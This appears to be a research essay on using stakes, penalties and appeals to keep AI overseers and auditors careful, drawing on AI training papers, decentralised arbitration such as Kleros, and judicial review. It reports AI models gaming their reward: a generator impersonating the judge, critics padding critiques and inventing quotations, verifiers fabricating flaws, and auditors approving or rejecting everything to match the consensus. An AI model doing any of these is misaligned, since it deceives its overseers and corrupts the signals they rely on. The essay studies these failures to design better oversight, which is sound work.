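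The fixed 0-or-1 rewards kept the auditor active without any penalties. It earned 1 point for exposing a bug and 1 for writing a test that correct code passed, but nothing for staying silent. Rewarding evidence of a check is thus an alternative to penalizing missed errors, at least where a machine can confirm that the test is valid. The rewards didn't make the solver more careful, though, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earned it zero.

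The successful run was a weak test of penalties for missed errors. Only two of its eight profiles penalized the auditor for staying silent about a wrong answer (0.2 points in one and 0.35 in the other), and the controller used them in 20 of the 80 rounds. Both profiles penalized a test that failed to expose the bug more heavily (0.65 and 1.25 points), so an auditor that suspected an error but couldn't demonstrate it would still have scored better by saying nothing.

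### Checking what the auditor passes

Agarwal and colleagues propose a screening protocol for work that has no trusted tests. A judge reviews every flagged answer and a hidden random share of the rest. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward. Answers the judge has not reviewed should not enter the training data as verified, and estimates of the system's overall value need inverse-probability weighting.

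The protocol deters misleading answers if the expected loss from giving one exceeds the gain. Let G be the penalty gap and g the gain from misleading. Let s₁ be the probability that a wrong answer reaches the judge, and s₂ the same probability for a good answer. The judge condemns wrong answers with probability a and good ones with probability b. The condition is

G(s₁a − s₂b) > g.

The left side shrinks if the solver sometimes makes mistakes when it is trying to be right. It falls by a fifth if 10% of the solver's attempts to be right turn out wrong and 10% of its attempts to be wrong turn out right.

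Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of good ones, and a tenth of the rest go to the judge at random. The judge then sees 64% of wrong answers and 19% of good ones. With a at 90%, b at 10% and a gain of 0.3 points, the penalty gap has to exceed 0.54 points to deter the solver. If the auditor stops flagging answers, the judge sees only the random tenth, and the gap has to exceed 3.75 points. The 1.5-point gap from the earlier example would therefore deter the solver when the auditor is working, but not when it flags nothing. For that gap to be enough without any flags, the developer would have to send more than 25% of answers to the judge at random.

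Random review ensures that some errors come to light, but it may not deter them. If the judge is weak, an auditor that flags good answers more often than wrong ones can even make misleading answers the safer choice. For example, if the judge rejects 60% of the misleading answers it reviews and 40% of the good ones, this happens once good answers are more than 1.5 times as likely as misleading ones to reach the judge.

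Agarwal and colleagues work out this condition for the solver but not the matching one for the auditor. A simplified case shows what the penalty for an exposed miss can do. Suppose a careful check costs the auditor 0.2 points and always finds an error if there is one, a catch earns 1 point, and the judge is never wrong. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, ρ the random review rate and M the penalty for an exposed miss. A careful auditor earns w − 0.2 points per answer, while a silent one loses wρM. Checking pays if

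w(1 + ρM) > 0.2.

Without a penalty, the auditor stops checking when fewer than 20% of the answers are wrong. With a 10% review rate, a 10-point penalty lowers that threshold to 10%, and a 30-point penalty lowers it to 5%. Each further halving of the threshold requires a much larger penalty or many more reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues report no experiment with a fallible judge or with random review of passed answers, so the protocol is still untested. A commenter on Hazan's post objected to relying on a dependable but resource-intensive way of settling disputes, since many alignment methods would work well if one existed. The commenter also suggested freezing the rewards once the solver had become good, to see whether its performance would collapse. That would have tested the claim that changing rewards keep the system in a state it would otherwise leave.

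### Critics paid by a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a fallible judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI model's judgments supply the reward for training another. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems to play both a generator, which solved the problem, and a critic, which argued against the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The generator's reward was the share of those eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

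Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Stability matters more in practice than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

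The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended entirely on the judge rejecting them. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic started inventing quotations.

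This reward differs from a stake on a verdict because the critic always gained from a rejection. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that was to accept or reject. The critic improved only slowly. Yet the same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong itself, so it could recognise errors that it struggled to convince the judge of. An overseer that loses its stake when a weaker reviewer disagrees might face the same difficulty, and could keep its stake more often by learning what that reviewer accepts.

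### Reviewing the reasons as well as the verdict

Rewarding an overseer for the right verdict doesn't show whether it had a good reason for that verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic guessing between right and wrong will be correct half the time, and when it is, it earns the same reward as one that found the mistake.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended on how close the score was to a human expert's, so a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. DeepSeek addressed this by having a second model check the verifier's reasons.

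Shao and colleagues then used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which judged whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented flaw could receive no reward. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the same ratings determined the reward, some of the gain could reflect the verifier learning to get higher ratings without writing better analyses.

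A staking scheme could do the same by making the overseer's loss depend on its stated reasons. An overseer that rejected the password change because of an imaginary flaw would then lose reward even though rejection was correct. Shao and colleagues report that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one, so reviewing the overseer's reasons may take less effort than judging the work again. *RLAC* (2025) divides the work similarly. A critic names one requirement that an answer probably fails, an outside validator checks only that requirement, and the result is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the answer.

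Checking the flaws an overseer reports can't reveal the ones it left out. The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a verifier's report with an expert's list of errors. It checks whether the verifier found the first fatal error, whether it found the relevant smaller ones, and whether it reported any that don't exist. This method requires an expert to list the errors first.

Developers also disagree about how heavily to penalize a missed error. *ReCrit* (2026) compares a scientific solution before and after a critic intervenes. The critic earns 1 point for turning a wrong solution into a right one and loses 1 for turning a right one wrong. It earns 0.6 for leaving a right solution right and loses only 0.1 if a wrong one stays wrong. This last penalty is small because an uncorrected error may reflect the limits of the critic's ability.

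These weights favour not intervening. If an intervention would fix half of the wrong solutions and spoil every right one, the critic should intervene only when it is more than about 74% sure that the solution is wrong. That caution is sensible if the critic is doing its best, but the critic loses only the same 0.1 points when it misses an error it could have found but didn't look for.

### Retraining the overseer on the reviewer's comments

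A penalty shows an AI overseer that it was wrong but not why. A developer can instead use the reviewer's comments to retrain it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on tasks with no definite answer. A small AI grader scored another model's work during training, and at intervals a stronger AI model, acting as the expert, graded a fresh sample in detail. Ye and Benton then trained the grader to reproduce those detailed assessments.

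On plans for AI alignment experiments, training against a corrected grader achieved the same improvement as having the expert grade everything, with a tenth as many expert assessments. On short stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement from full expert grading, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments. Training against an uncorrected grader achieved only 39% of the possible improvement on the plans and 8% on the stories.

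The expert's written comments mattered in the story experiment. A grader trained only on the expert's scores quickly stopped agreeing with the expert, and the model under training learned to exploit it sooner. Ye and Benton didn't compare their method with a penalty for wrong grades. But a record of only which verdicts were overturned contains even less information than those scores, so a company that pays for reviews should keep the reviewer's reasons and use them in the overseer's next round of training.

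## Deposits in decentralised arbitration and in networks that check AI output

Developers can penalise a model during training, but staking on verdicts after deployment needs deposits that somebody can lose. Kleros, an online service that settles disputes between people who agreed in advance to accept its rulings, already takes such deposits from human jurors. A juror loses the deposit by voting for a different outcome from the one that finally wins, and no separate reviewer decides whether the juror was right.

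### How a Kleros case works

Lesaege, George and Ast (2020), in *Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0*, explain the process with an invented dispute. Alice hires Bob to build a website and says that his work falls short of what they agreed. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that moves money by fixed rules, holds the payment and names Kleros as the arbitrator. The case then goes through six steps:

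1. People who want to serve as jurors stake PNK, Kleros's own token, in a court that suits their skills, such as one for website quality.
2. The system draws jurors at random, three in this example. Staking more tokens raises a person's chance of selection. The draw can pick the same person twice, which gives that person two votes and puts twice as much at risk.
3. The jurors read the evidence and the court's written policy, then submit their votes in coded form. They reveal them once voting has closed, so nobody can copy another juror's vote or change their own. Some low-stakes courts may let jurors vote openly instead.
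4. The option with the most votes wins.
5. A party who dislikes the ruling can appeal. Each appeal goes to a panel of twice the previous size plus one, so a panel of 3 leads to panels of 7, 15 and 31.
6. When the appeals end, the system settles every round against the final ruling. Any juror who voted for another option loses the deposit. The jurors in the same round who voted for the winner share it, along with that round's fees.

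An appeal requires someone to pay everyone on the larger panel. In one version, both sides put up the money in advance, and a side that fails to do so loses by default. Outsiders can pay on a side's behalf, and if that side wins, they earn part of the other side's extra stake.

Suppose each of three jurors has a $2 deposit at risk and the parties pay $1.20 per juror. (Kleros takes its deposits in PNK and pays fees in another cryptocurrency, but dollars keep the example simple.) The first round then settles like this:

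| Jurors who voted for the final winner | Each of them gains | Each of the others loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.20 | – |
| 2 | $2.80 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $7.60 | $2.00 |

The outcome in the last row can occur only if an appeal reverses the first panel's decision. The outvoted juror then collects all the fees and the other two jurors' lost deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

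Counting votes this way suits a choice between two options. With several similar options, honest jurors can split their votes and let the wrong option win. If the jurors could give Bob another seven, eight or nine days, those who favoured more time might divide three ways and lose to a minority who wanted to refuse it. The same can happen when a company asks overseers to choose among five possible repairs, but not when it asks them to accept or reject a single change.

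### When it pays to read the evidence

Lesaege and colleagues also work out when jurors do better by reading the evidence than by guessing. Let M be the number of jurors on the panel, f the fee per juror, D the deposit and e the cost of reading. A juror who reads votes for the eventual winner with probability p, and one who guesses does so with probability t. Reading should leave a profit:

(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e > 0

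and guessing should lose money:

(f + D)(t/p)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D < 0.

The fees and deposits form a pot of M(f + D), which the jurors who voted for the winner divide equally. The term (1 − p)^M is the chance that nobody on the panel voted for the winner. If we ignore that small chance, a juror who reads gets back f + D on average, and a juror who guesses gets t/p times as much.

For the panel of three with its $1.20 fee and $2 deposit, suppose that reading costs $1, p is 90% and t is 50%. A juror who reads gets back $3.20 on average, which leaves a profit of 20 cents after subtracting the $2 deposit and the $1 cost of reading. A juror who guesses gets back $1.78 on average and loses 22 cents per case.

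These deposits are much smaller than the $41.67 in the earlier example. There, the company reviewed only one verdict in ten, and the overseer kept its fee even if a reviewer overturned its verdict. A Kleros juror who votes for the losing side loses the fee too, and the system compares every vote with the result. With the accuracies from the earlier example, 90% and 60%, a deposit of about $2.40 would be enough to make guessing unprofitable. However, somebody has to pay three jurors for every verdict.

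Guessing becomes more attractive when most cases go the same way. If a court sides with freelancers 80% of the time, a juror who always votes for the freelancer earns 84 cents per case, more than four times as much as one who reads the case. The deposit would have to exceed $9.50 for this strategy to lose money. The same problem arises in code review when most changes are sound.

Both conditions assume that the other jurors read the evidence and make independent mistakes. Suppose the other two always vote for the freelancer, who deserves to win half the time. If nobody appeals, a third juror who does the same earns $1.20 per case for no work. A juror who reads the evidence and votes on the merits loses $1.40 on average, because the panel rules for the freelancer regardless. So a juror's best choice can be to do whatever the others do, whether that is honest effort or laziness.

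Appeals can break this pattern, because a juror who reads collects $7.60 when a later panel reverses the other two jurors' ruling. Reading pays better than joining them if appeals reverse more than about 45% of wrong rulings and never overturn a correct one.

### What the record shows

The rate of reversal is therefore the figure to look for, but the published totals only count cases. Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, replies to a critic in *Kleros* and reports 1,365 disputes and 779 jurors, apparently as of late 2022. More recently, Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, says only that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. These totals don't include how many cases went to appeal, how many appeals changed the ruling or how often jurors lost deposits. Votes and payments go through a public blockchain, so researchers should be able to calculate these rates from its records.

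Accuracy is harder to establish because it requires a standard other than the jury's own ruling. The test that gave 99 Kleros disputes to AI models compared them with the human jurors but had no independent answers to check either against. Lesaege and colleagues wrote in 2020 that honest jurors had largely come out ahead financially, as expected, in experiments and practical applications. This doesn't show that the jurors who made money were right. Sharma fairly complains that critics have not shown with sound data that such juries reach unjust results, but evidence that the results are just is also missing.

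### Guessing the majority

Kleros is a Schelling game, which pays voters for matching one another in the hope that they will agree on the truth. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked where people would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Even in this standard example, the obvious answer seems to depend on whom one asks. Lesaege and colleagues give the usual answer as the information booth at Grand Central at noon, while Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, a June 2026 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, suggests Times Square at noon.

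Hochgürtel argues that Kleros rewards jurors for predicting the majority instead of judging the case. Parties would probably settle a dispute with an obvious answer, so the cases that reach a jury often don't have one. Where jurors do share an expectation, it may rest on a prejudice or a mistake. A juror who sees the mistake but expects the others to make it still has a financial reason to vote with them.

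Tan's 2022 blog post *Kleros*, to which Sharma was replying, compares this to a rule among school pupils that you should pick C if you can't solve a multiple-choice question. The rule is a harmless superstition in an exam, but when jurors are paid for agreeing, each one who follows it makes it more profitable for the others. Tan proposed testing for this by giving two groups the same case, with an obvious but unjust answer available to only one group, and comparing their votes. Sharma called the experiment a good suggestion.

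Hochgürtel also claims that even a correct guess is not a judgment, so Kleros rulings shouldn't count as arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce. This objection matters to people who want a court to enforce a ruling. A company checking code mainly wants its overseers to find the flaws, so the arguments about shared mistakes are the ones that apply to it.

Kleros responds that jurors have to predict more than the current panel's votes. Their deposits depend on the result of the last appeal, so they should vote as they expect a later, larger panel to vote, without knowing who will sit on it. Lesaege and colleagues add that this makes copying other jurors' votes less useful in courts where jurors vote openly.

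The payments partly support this answer. Suppose three jurors decide whether to accept the flawed password change. One notices that the old session stays active after the reset, but is sure that the other two will accept the change because it passed its tests. Voting to accept earns $1.20 if the ruling stands and loses $2 if an appeal reverses it. Voting to reject earns $7.60 after a reversal and loses $2 otherwise. Rejecting has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a reversal is above 25%. For a panel of M jurors, the threshold is 1/(M + 1), regardless of the fee and the deposit.

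Alice or Bob would appeal a bad ruling, but nobody appeals when jurors mistakenly accept flawed code. Without random audits or paid challengers, a juror who spotted the flaw would expect the acceptance to stand and would do better by voting to accept the code.

Sharma also denies that Kleros jurors must work in isolation. They can publish their analyses, and some have debated cases in Telegram groups. Discussion could let the juror who found the password flaw persuade the others before they vote, but it could equally let one confident juror mislead the whole panel. A later reviewer would learn less from a panel whose members repeat one person's mistake.

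### Larger panels and what they cost

Accord, a design by Fabian Schuh for the Solana blockchain, follows Kleros closely enough to show what larger panels can achieve. Schuh applies the Condorcet jury theorem, which gives the chance that a majority is right when jurors make independent mistakes. The results depend heavily on how good the individual jurors are:

| Panel size | Juror fees at $1.20 each | Each juror right 40% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 90% |
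|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.60 | 35% | 57% | 97% |
| 7 | $8.40 | 29% | 61% | 99.7% |
| 15 | $18.00 | 21% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 31 | $37.20 | 13% | 71% | over 99.9% |

Appeals to larger panels add little when jurors are good and improve verdicts only slowly when jurors are mediocre. When most jurors share a misconception, a larger panel is more likely to confirm it. This is the weak point in Kleros's answer to Hochgürtel, because Kleros draws later panels from the same pool as earlier ones.

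Independence would be even harder to obtain with AI jurors, because frontier models share so many of their errors. In the extreme case, if all 31 jurors were copies of one model and always voted the same way, they would all collect their fees and never lose a deposit, even if every verdict was wrong.

Accord changes several of Kleros's rules. A juror can hold only one seat on a panel. Each court chooses one token for deposits and another for fees, and can admit only people with a particular credential, such as a dentist's licence. Tokens affect a juror's chance of being drawn but not the weight of their vote, unlike on UMA, where one large holder changed the result of a $7 million betting market in March 2025. For questions with a numerical answer, a court can take the median vote and, by default, treat any juror within 1% of it as right.

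As on Kleros, a juror counts as wrong if the final ruling goes against their vote. Schuh distinguishes the security of the system, meaning that it counts the votes honestly, from the correctness of the ruling, which depends on what the jurors know.

Schuh's example is a dispute over 2,000 USDC (tokens worth about $1 each). The person who files it pays 20 USDC, of which 15 goes to three jurors and 5 goes towards a reward for a successful appeal. If two jurors vote for the winner, each receives 7 USDC and half of what the third loses. The first appeal costs another 75 USDC, and a party who wins it gets 45 back, so correcting a mistake costs 30 USDC. That is reasonable for a 2,000 USDC dispute, but the same structure would be far too expensive for verdicts that earn a $1 fee.

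Schuh does not discuss using Accord to check AI output. Accord has two example programs, one for lists that people can challenge and one for holding disputed payments. The evaluation uses calculations and 200,000 simulated draws of jurors, so it tests how jurors are selected, not whether deposits improve their judgement.

### TRUST and its outvoted auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies sealed votes and deposits directly to AI output. It breaks an AI model's written reasoning into small steps and sends each to several auditors. Programs check calculations, language models check ordinary reasoning, and people check the hardest steps. A later *TRUST* paper (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to teams of AI agents and traces each failure back to its source. An agent that received bad input from another isn't blamed for it, but a reviewing agent that approved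 bad work counts as negligent.

An auditor who agrees with the consensus earns a reward R. One who disagrees loses a penalty P, but only some of the time, and how often depends on reputation. Reputation r runs from 0 to 1, and each vote moves it a tenth of the way towards 1 if the auditor agreed with the consensus or towards 0 if not. The probability of a penalty for disagreeing is

p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r).

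In both versions of the paper, the example sets R at 6, P at 8, p_min at 20% and p_max at 50%. An auditor with no reputation who agrees with the consensus 70% of the time earns

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0

per step. The 2026 version attributes this figure to an auditor with a high reputation, who would in fact earn up to 3.72.

The formula protects reliable auditors from losing much over an occasional mistake, which should make honest people more willing to take part. But it also gives reliable auditors less reason to be careful on any one vote. Being outvoted costs an auditor with a perfect reputation 7.6 on average, counting the lost reward, compared with 10 for an auditor with no reputation. Outvoted auditors also lose some reputation, but a trusted auditor could still skim now and then without losing much.

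A vote counts as "incorrect" here if it disagrees with the result, and the voting rule can make that very different from being wrong. In the 2026 example, five people audit a hard step, which passes only if at least four vote for it. Honest auditors are wrong 30% of the time, and one auditor in ten always votes wrongly on purpose. Huang and colleagues put the chance that a sound step passes at about 85%, but their formula gives 39%. If three auditors correctly vote to pass a step and two vote against it, the step fails and the three correct votes count as "incorrect".

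This rewards auditors for voting "fail" without looking. If 80% of the steps are sound and all five auditors have equal stakes, an honest auditor who checks each step agrees with the result about 64% of the time. An auditor who always votes "fail" agrees about 87% of the time and so earns more.

The 2025 version warns of the opposite shortcut, approving everything. It estimates that 70–85% of reasoning steps are correct, so an auditor who does this can do well if the panel usually finds the right answer. Huang and colleagues expect such an auditor's reputation to suffer eventually. But reputation settles at the rate of agreement, so an auditor who approves everything and agrees 80% of the time would end up with a better reputation than a careful one who agrees 70% of the time.

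They propose planting steps with known errors, much as Rahman's restaurant owner takes money from the till. On those steps, at least, a vote marked wrong would be false and not just in the minority. The planted steps would have to be fairly common. If 80% of the ordinary steps are sound and careful auditors are right 70% of the time on all steps, more than one step in eight must be planted before careful checking earns more than approving everything, even if checking costs nothing.

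### What the TRUST experiments tested

Huang and colleagues tested the 2025 version of TRUST on 200 reasoning samples with a known correct verdict for each step. TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote of AI models and 67.7% for the best single model. When they flipped 20% of the votes to imitate dishonest auditors, TRUST scored 63.4% and the majority vote 61.4%. TRUST's lead over the majority vote therefore narrowed from 3.7 points to 2.0, although the paper describes it as widening with more corruption. TRUST's results also varied by several points between runs.

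A second test checked whether auditors favour their own model family. TRUST scored 34.1%, better than the other voting schemes but far below the 60.9% of a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. That model approved its own reasoning much more often than the reasoning of the other model in the test. Some of this may be favouritism, but the other model was much smaller, so GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning may also have been better. A company that compared only bias scores could replace its most accurate auditor with a less accurate panel.

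The best result came from a very small test in which 15 doctoral students checked ten school mathematics problems alongside programs and AI models. TRUST reached an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and people working without it reached 0.77. Versions that split the reasoning at random or into pieces of fixed length scored 0.40, so most of the benefit seems to come from how TRUST splits the reasoning.

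None of these comparisons measures whether a deposit makes an auditor more careful. The evidence on incentives comes from a theorem and simulated earnings, which both assume fixed error rates. In the simulation, an honest auditor is wrong 30% of the time whatever the penalty, so the simulation can show that honest auditors would make money but not that the risk of losing it would improve their work.

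### Challenging an AI judge

In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), challengers put up deposits, while the AI judge risks nothing. The paper proposes a market for questions that no future event will settle, such as which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders bet on the answer and submit evidence, which for this example consists of test questions with their answers. After a set number of submissions, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of the questions correctly.

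Someone has to keep irrelevant, wrong or duplicate questions out of the market. Hossain and colleagues reject a jury of traders, because traders would approve whatever helped their own bets. They instead use a frontier AI model, which accepts or rejects each submission and explains why. Anyone who disagrees can then bid for the right to challenge the decision by offering a stake. The winning bidder submits a written argument, and the same model decides again after reading it. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger recovers the stake and receives a small reward. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

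A challenger is therefore "wrong" if the judge isn't persuaded. With a $20 stake and a $5 reward, a challenge is worth making only if the challenger is more than 80% sure of persuading the judge. Suppose the judge reverses only half of its mistakes when challenged. People who know that it erred would then lose $7.50 on average by challenging it. Traders whose bets depend on the decision might challenge anyway, but mistakes that affect nobody's bet much would stand.

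The paper proves that if the filtering of evidence works, traders do best by reporting their true beliefs, and the market can be set up so that they gain almost nothing by withholding evidence. The challenge procedure is still only a proposal, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure. The proposal has no independent reviewer, but a company adapting it for code review could add one by sending challenges to a different model, and could make the first judge's operator stake money as well.

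### Rerunning the computation

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgment. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's platform for proving that an operator ran an AI model as promised. Running the same model twice can give slightly different answers, partly because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. EigenAI fixes the chip type, the software versions and the random seed, so that an honest rerun produces the same output, byte for byte.

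The operator posts a deposit and publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. A randomly chosen committee then reruns the request inside protected hardware and compares the two outputs. The answer stands if at least two-thirds of the committee reproduce it byte for byte. Otherwise the operator loses stake, and the committee's majority output replaces the answer. The design assumes that at least two-thirds of the stake behind the committee is honest. The committee still votes, but its members compare outputs, so they don't need to guess one another's opinions.

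In this system, an output is wrong if it differs from what the specified model would have produced. If the overseer in the password example ran exactly as agreed and accepted the flawed change, every rerun would accept it too, and the operator would keep the deposit. A rerun would catch an operator that had secretly used a cheaper model or made up the verdict.

That is still useful for staking, because operators save effort mainly by running less computation than they promised. Suppose the company specifies a careful review procedure that costs $1 per verdict, and the operator could save that dollar by substituting a quick skim. If the company has someone rerun one verdict in ten, and a rerun always exposes the substitution, a $10 deposit removes the gain. The earlier example needed a $41.67 deposit because a human or AI reviewer could see only the verdict, and careless verdicts are often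 right.

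## How judges respond to the risk of reversal

Rerunning a computation can show that an operator skipped the agreed work, but not whether the overseer judged well. Courts have the longest experience with decision-makers whose judgments someone else can overturn. Modern judges rarely lose money when they are reversed, but they may lose reputation, a promotion or influence over the law, which is far less than English jurors once risked. In Shavell's model, the threat of an appeal alone improves judges' decisions.

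### The writ of attaint

In medieval England, someone who lost a case by a jury's verdict could seek a writ of attaint, which accused the twelve jurors of giving a false verdict under oath. A new jury of twenty-four then decided the question again. If it found the verdict false, the court corrected the wrong and punished the original jurors. According to the encyclopedia entry *Writ of attaint*, the Crown could bring the writ in criminal cases and either party could in civil ones. Jurors could go to prison, forfeit their goods and become legally "infamous", so that courts would no longer accept their oath.

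For centuries, English law corrected a jury's mistakes of fact by having a larger jury review the verdict, as *The Attaint*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains. This procedure had most of the parts of a staking scheme. The jurors had something to lose, the losing party could trigger a review, and the reviewers had taken no part in the first verdict. The second jury had to be twice as large because an equal number of people could not set aside the oath of twelve. Panels on Kleros grow at almost the same rate with each appeal. The accuser could show the larger jury only the evidence that the first jury had heard, so the first jurors did not risk punishment for overlooking evidence they had never seen.

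Attaint died out in criminal cases by the end of the 15th century, and in civil cases it slowly gave way to new trials. *The Attaint* attributes this to a gradual change in what juries did rather than a fault in the remedy. Courts had expected early jurors to know the facts themselves, so a false verdict looked like perjury. Later jurors weighed witnesses' testimony and could get a case wrong while doing their best, so it made little sense to punish them as liars.

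The new trial kept attaint's review but dropped its penalty. It only cancelled a wrong verdict and made the parties start again, whereas attaint replaced the verdict with a right one.

Like the later jurors, an AI overseer can be careful and still be wrong. In the running example, a careful overseer loses its stake on 1.8% of verdicts. A fee can cover that risk when the stake is $41.67, but could hardly cover it if the penalty were prison and ruin. A ruinous penalty might also make reviewers reluctant to overturn verdicts, which would weaken the incentive it was meant to create. The long use of attaint doesn't show that fear of punishment made jurors more accurate. Testing that requires data on individual decisions.

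### Appeals courts under the Supreme Court

In the US federal system, appeals courts review trial judges' decisions, and the Supreme Court reviews the appeals courts' decisions. The appeals courts mostly decide cases as the Supreme Court would. Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, tested whether fear of reversal could be the reason. The Supreme Court reviews very few appeals court decisions, but it is much more likely to review some kinds of case than others. If fear of reversal explains the appeals courts' compliance, they should follow the Supreme Court most closely in the kinds of case it is most likely to review.

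Klein and Hume studied 450 appeals court decisions from 1961 to 1990, 15 for each year, on whether a search by the authorities was lawful. They used an existing statistical model to predict how the Supreme Court would have ruled on each search, based on facts such as where it took place and whether the searchers had a warrant. The appeals courts' decisions matched the prediction in 354 cases, or 78.7%.

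The next step was to estimate how likely the Supreme Court was to review each case if the appeals court ruled against its apparent preference. Review was more likely if the trial judge had published an opinion, if the full appeals court had heard the case instead of the usual three judges, or if appeals courts disagreed about a legal issue in it. It was less likely in years when the appeals courts decided more cases. Grouping the 450 cases by this estimate gives the opposite of what fear of reversal would predict:

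| Estimated chance of review | Cases | Decided as the Supreme Court would |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | 353 | 82% |
| 30–50% | 21 | 71% |
| Over 50% | 76 | 67% |

The pattern remained after Klein and Hume controlled for the judges' ideology and how clearly the facts supported one outcome. Raising the chance of review from 10% to 50% lowered the chance of a matching decision by about 6 percentage points, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

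One objection is that the Supreme Court prefers to review unsettled questions, on which judges find its views hardest to guess and may care most about getting their own way. Klein and Hume's control for clarity partly addresses this objection. They also point to growing caseloads. The appeals courts decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so any one decision became much less likely to be reviewed. Yet judges in 1990 were only about 2% less likely to match the Supreme Court, and that estimate was very uncertain.

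One result did fit the idea that judges fear reversal. Appeals courts that the Supreme Court had recently reversed unusually often were somewhat more likely to match its preferences afterwards. A court at the 80th percentile for recent reversals was about 4 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 20th, and the most reversed court was about 17 points more likely than the least reversed.

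Klein and Hume therefore claim only that the risk of reversal can't explain most of judges' compliance, not that judges ignore it. They suggest that judges want to reach legally sound decisions and know from their shared training what those are. Busy judges may also save time by asking how courts usually decide such cases. Klein and Hume acknowledge that both suggestions are speculative. They add that trial judges might take the threat of reversal more seriously, because higher courts review their decisions more often.

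*Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* (Berlemann and Christmann, 2016) used case records from a German trial court and found that easily observed features of a case predicted whether anyone would appeal. Among cases of similar complexity, judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely. How hard judges work is closer to what a stake is meant to influence than which side they favour. The evidence comes from only one court, but it supports keeping audits unpredictable.

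The threat of reversal also depends on what the losing party expects. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model parties' beliefs about their chances and conclude that if the parties are pessimistic enough, appeals do little to correct errors or control judges' incentives. Even cheap appeals might do little to discipline a company's AI overseers if the coding agents' operators assumed they would lose.

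### What a reversal costs a judge

Federal judges in the United States serve for life, so a lost promotion is one of the few ways a reversal could hurt them. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, followed 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onwards. Their data cover 36,194 judge-years (one judge serving for one year) and include 232 promotions to an appeals court, an average chance of 0.64% a year. For each judge-year, they estimated how often appeals courts had failed to uphold the judge's earlier decisions, then tested whether that rate predicted promotion.

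Judges who were reversed more often were slightly less likely to be promoted. A judge whose reversal rate was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely judges' rates vary) above average had about 15% lower odds of promotion that year. For a judge with an average chance of promotion, that would lower the annual chance from 0.64% to about 0.55%, and the ten-year chance from about 6.2% to 5.3%.

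Politics mattered far more. The odds of promotion were about eight times as high when the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had appointed the judge. Judges who published one standard deviation more opinions had about 43% higher odds of promotion. If these associations reflect what presidents reward, a judge who wants promotion might gain more from writing another opinion than from rechecking the last one.

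A judge may have a high reversal rate because they make more mistakes or because they have drawn harsher appeals panels. Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by using the random assignment of panels. Their estimates suggested that presidents penalise real errors and disregard bad luck, but were too imprecise to support a conclusion, because only 116 promotions remained in this part of the analysis and the harshness of a judge's panels was a fairly weak predictor of the judge's reversal rate. The main result depends on the long period covered. An earlier study of 2001–2012 had found no link between reversals and promotion, and Davidson and colleagues found none either when they used only those years, probably because there were too few promotions.

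Neither American study measures accuracy. Klein and Hume compared decisions with a forecast of the Supreme Court's view, and Davidson and colleagues counted anything other than a full affirmance as a reversal. A judge who followed a mistaken higher court would score well on both measures, and reviewing courts have their own biases. The promotion study doesn't test whether judges decide differently because they hope for promotion.

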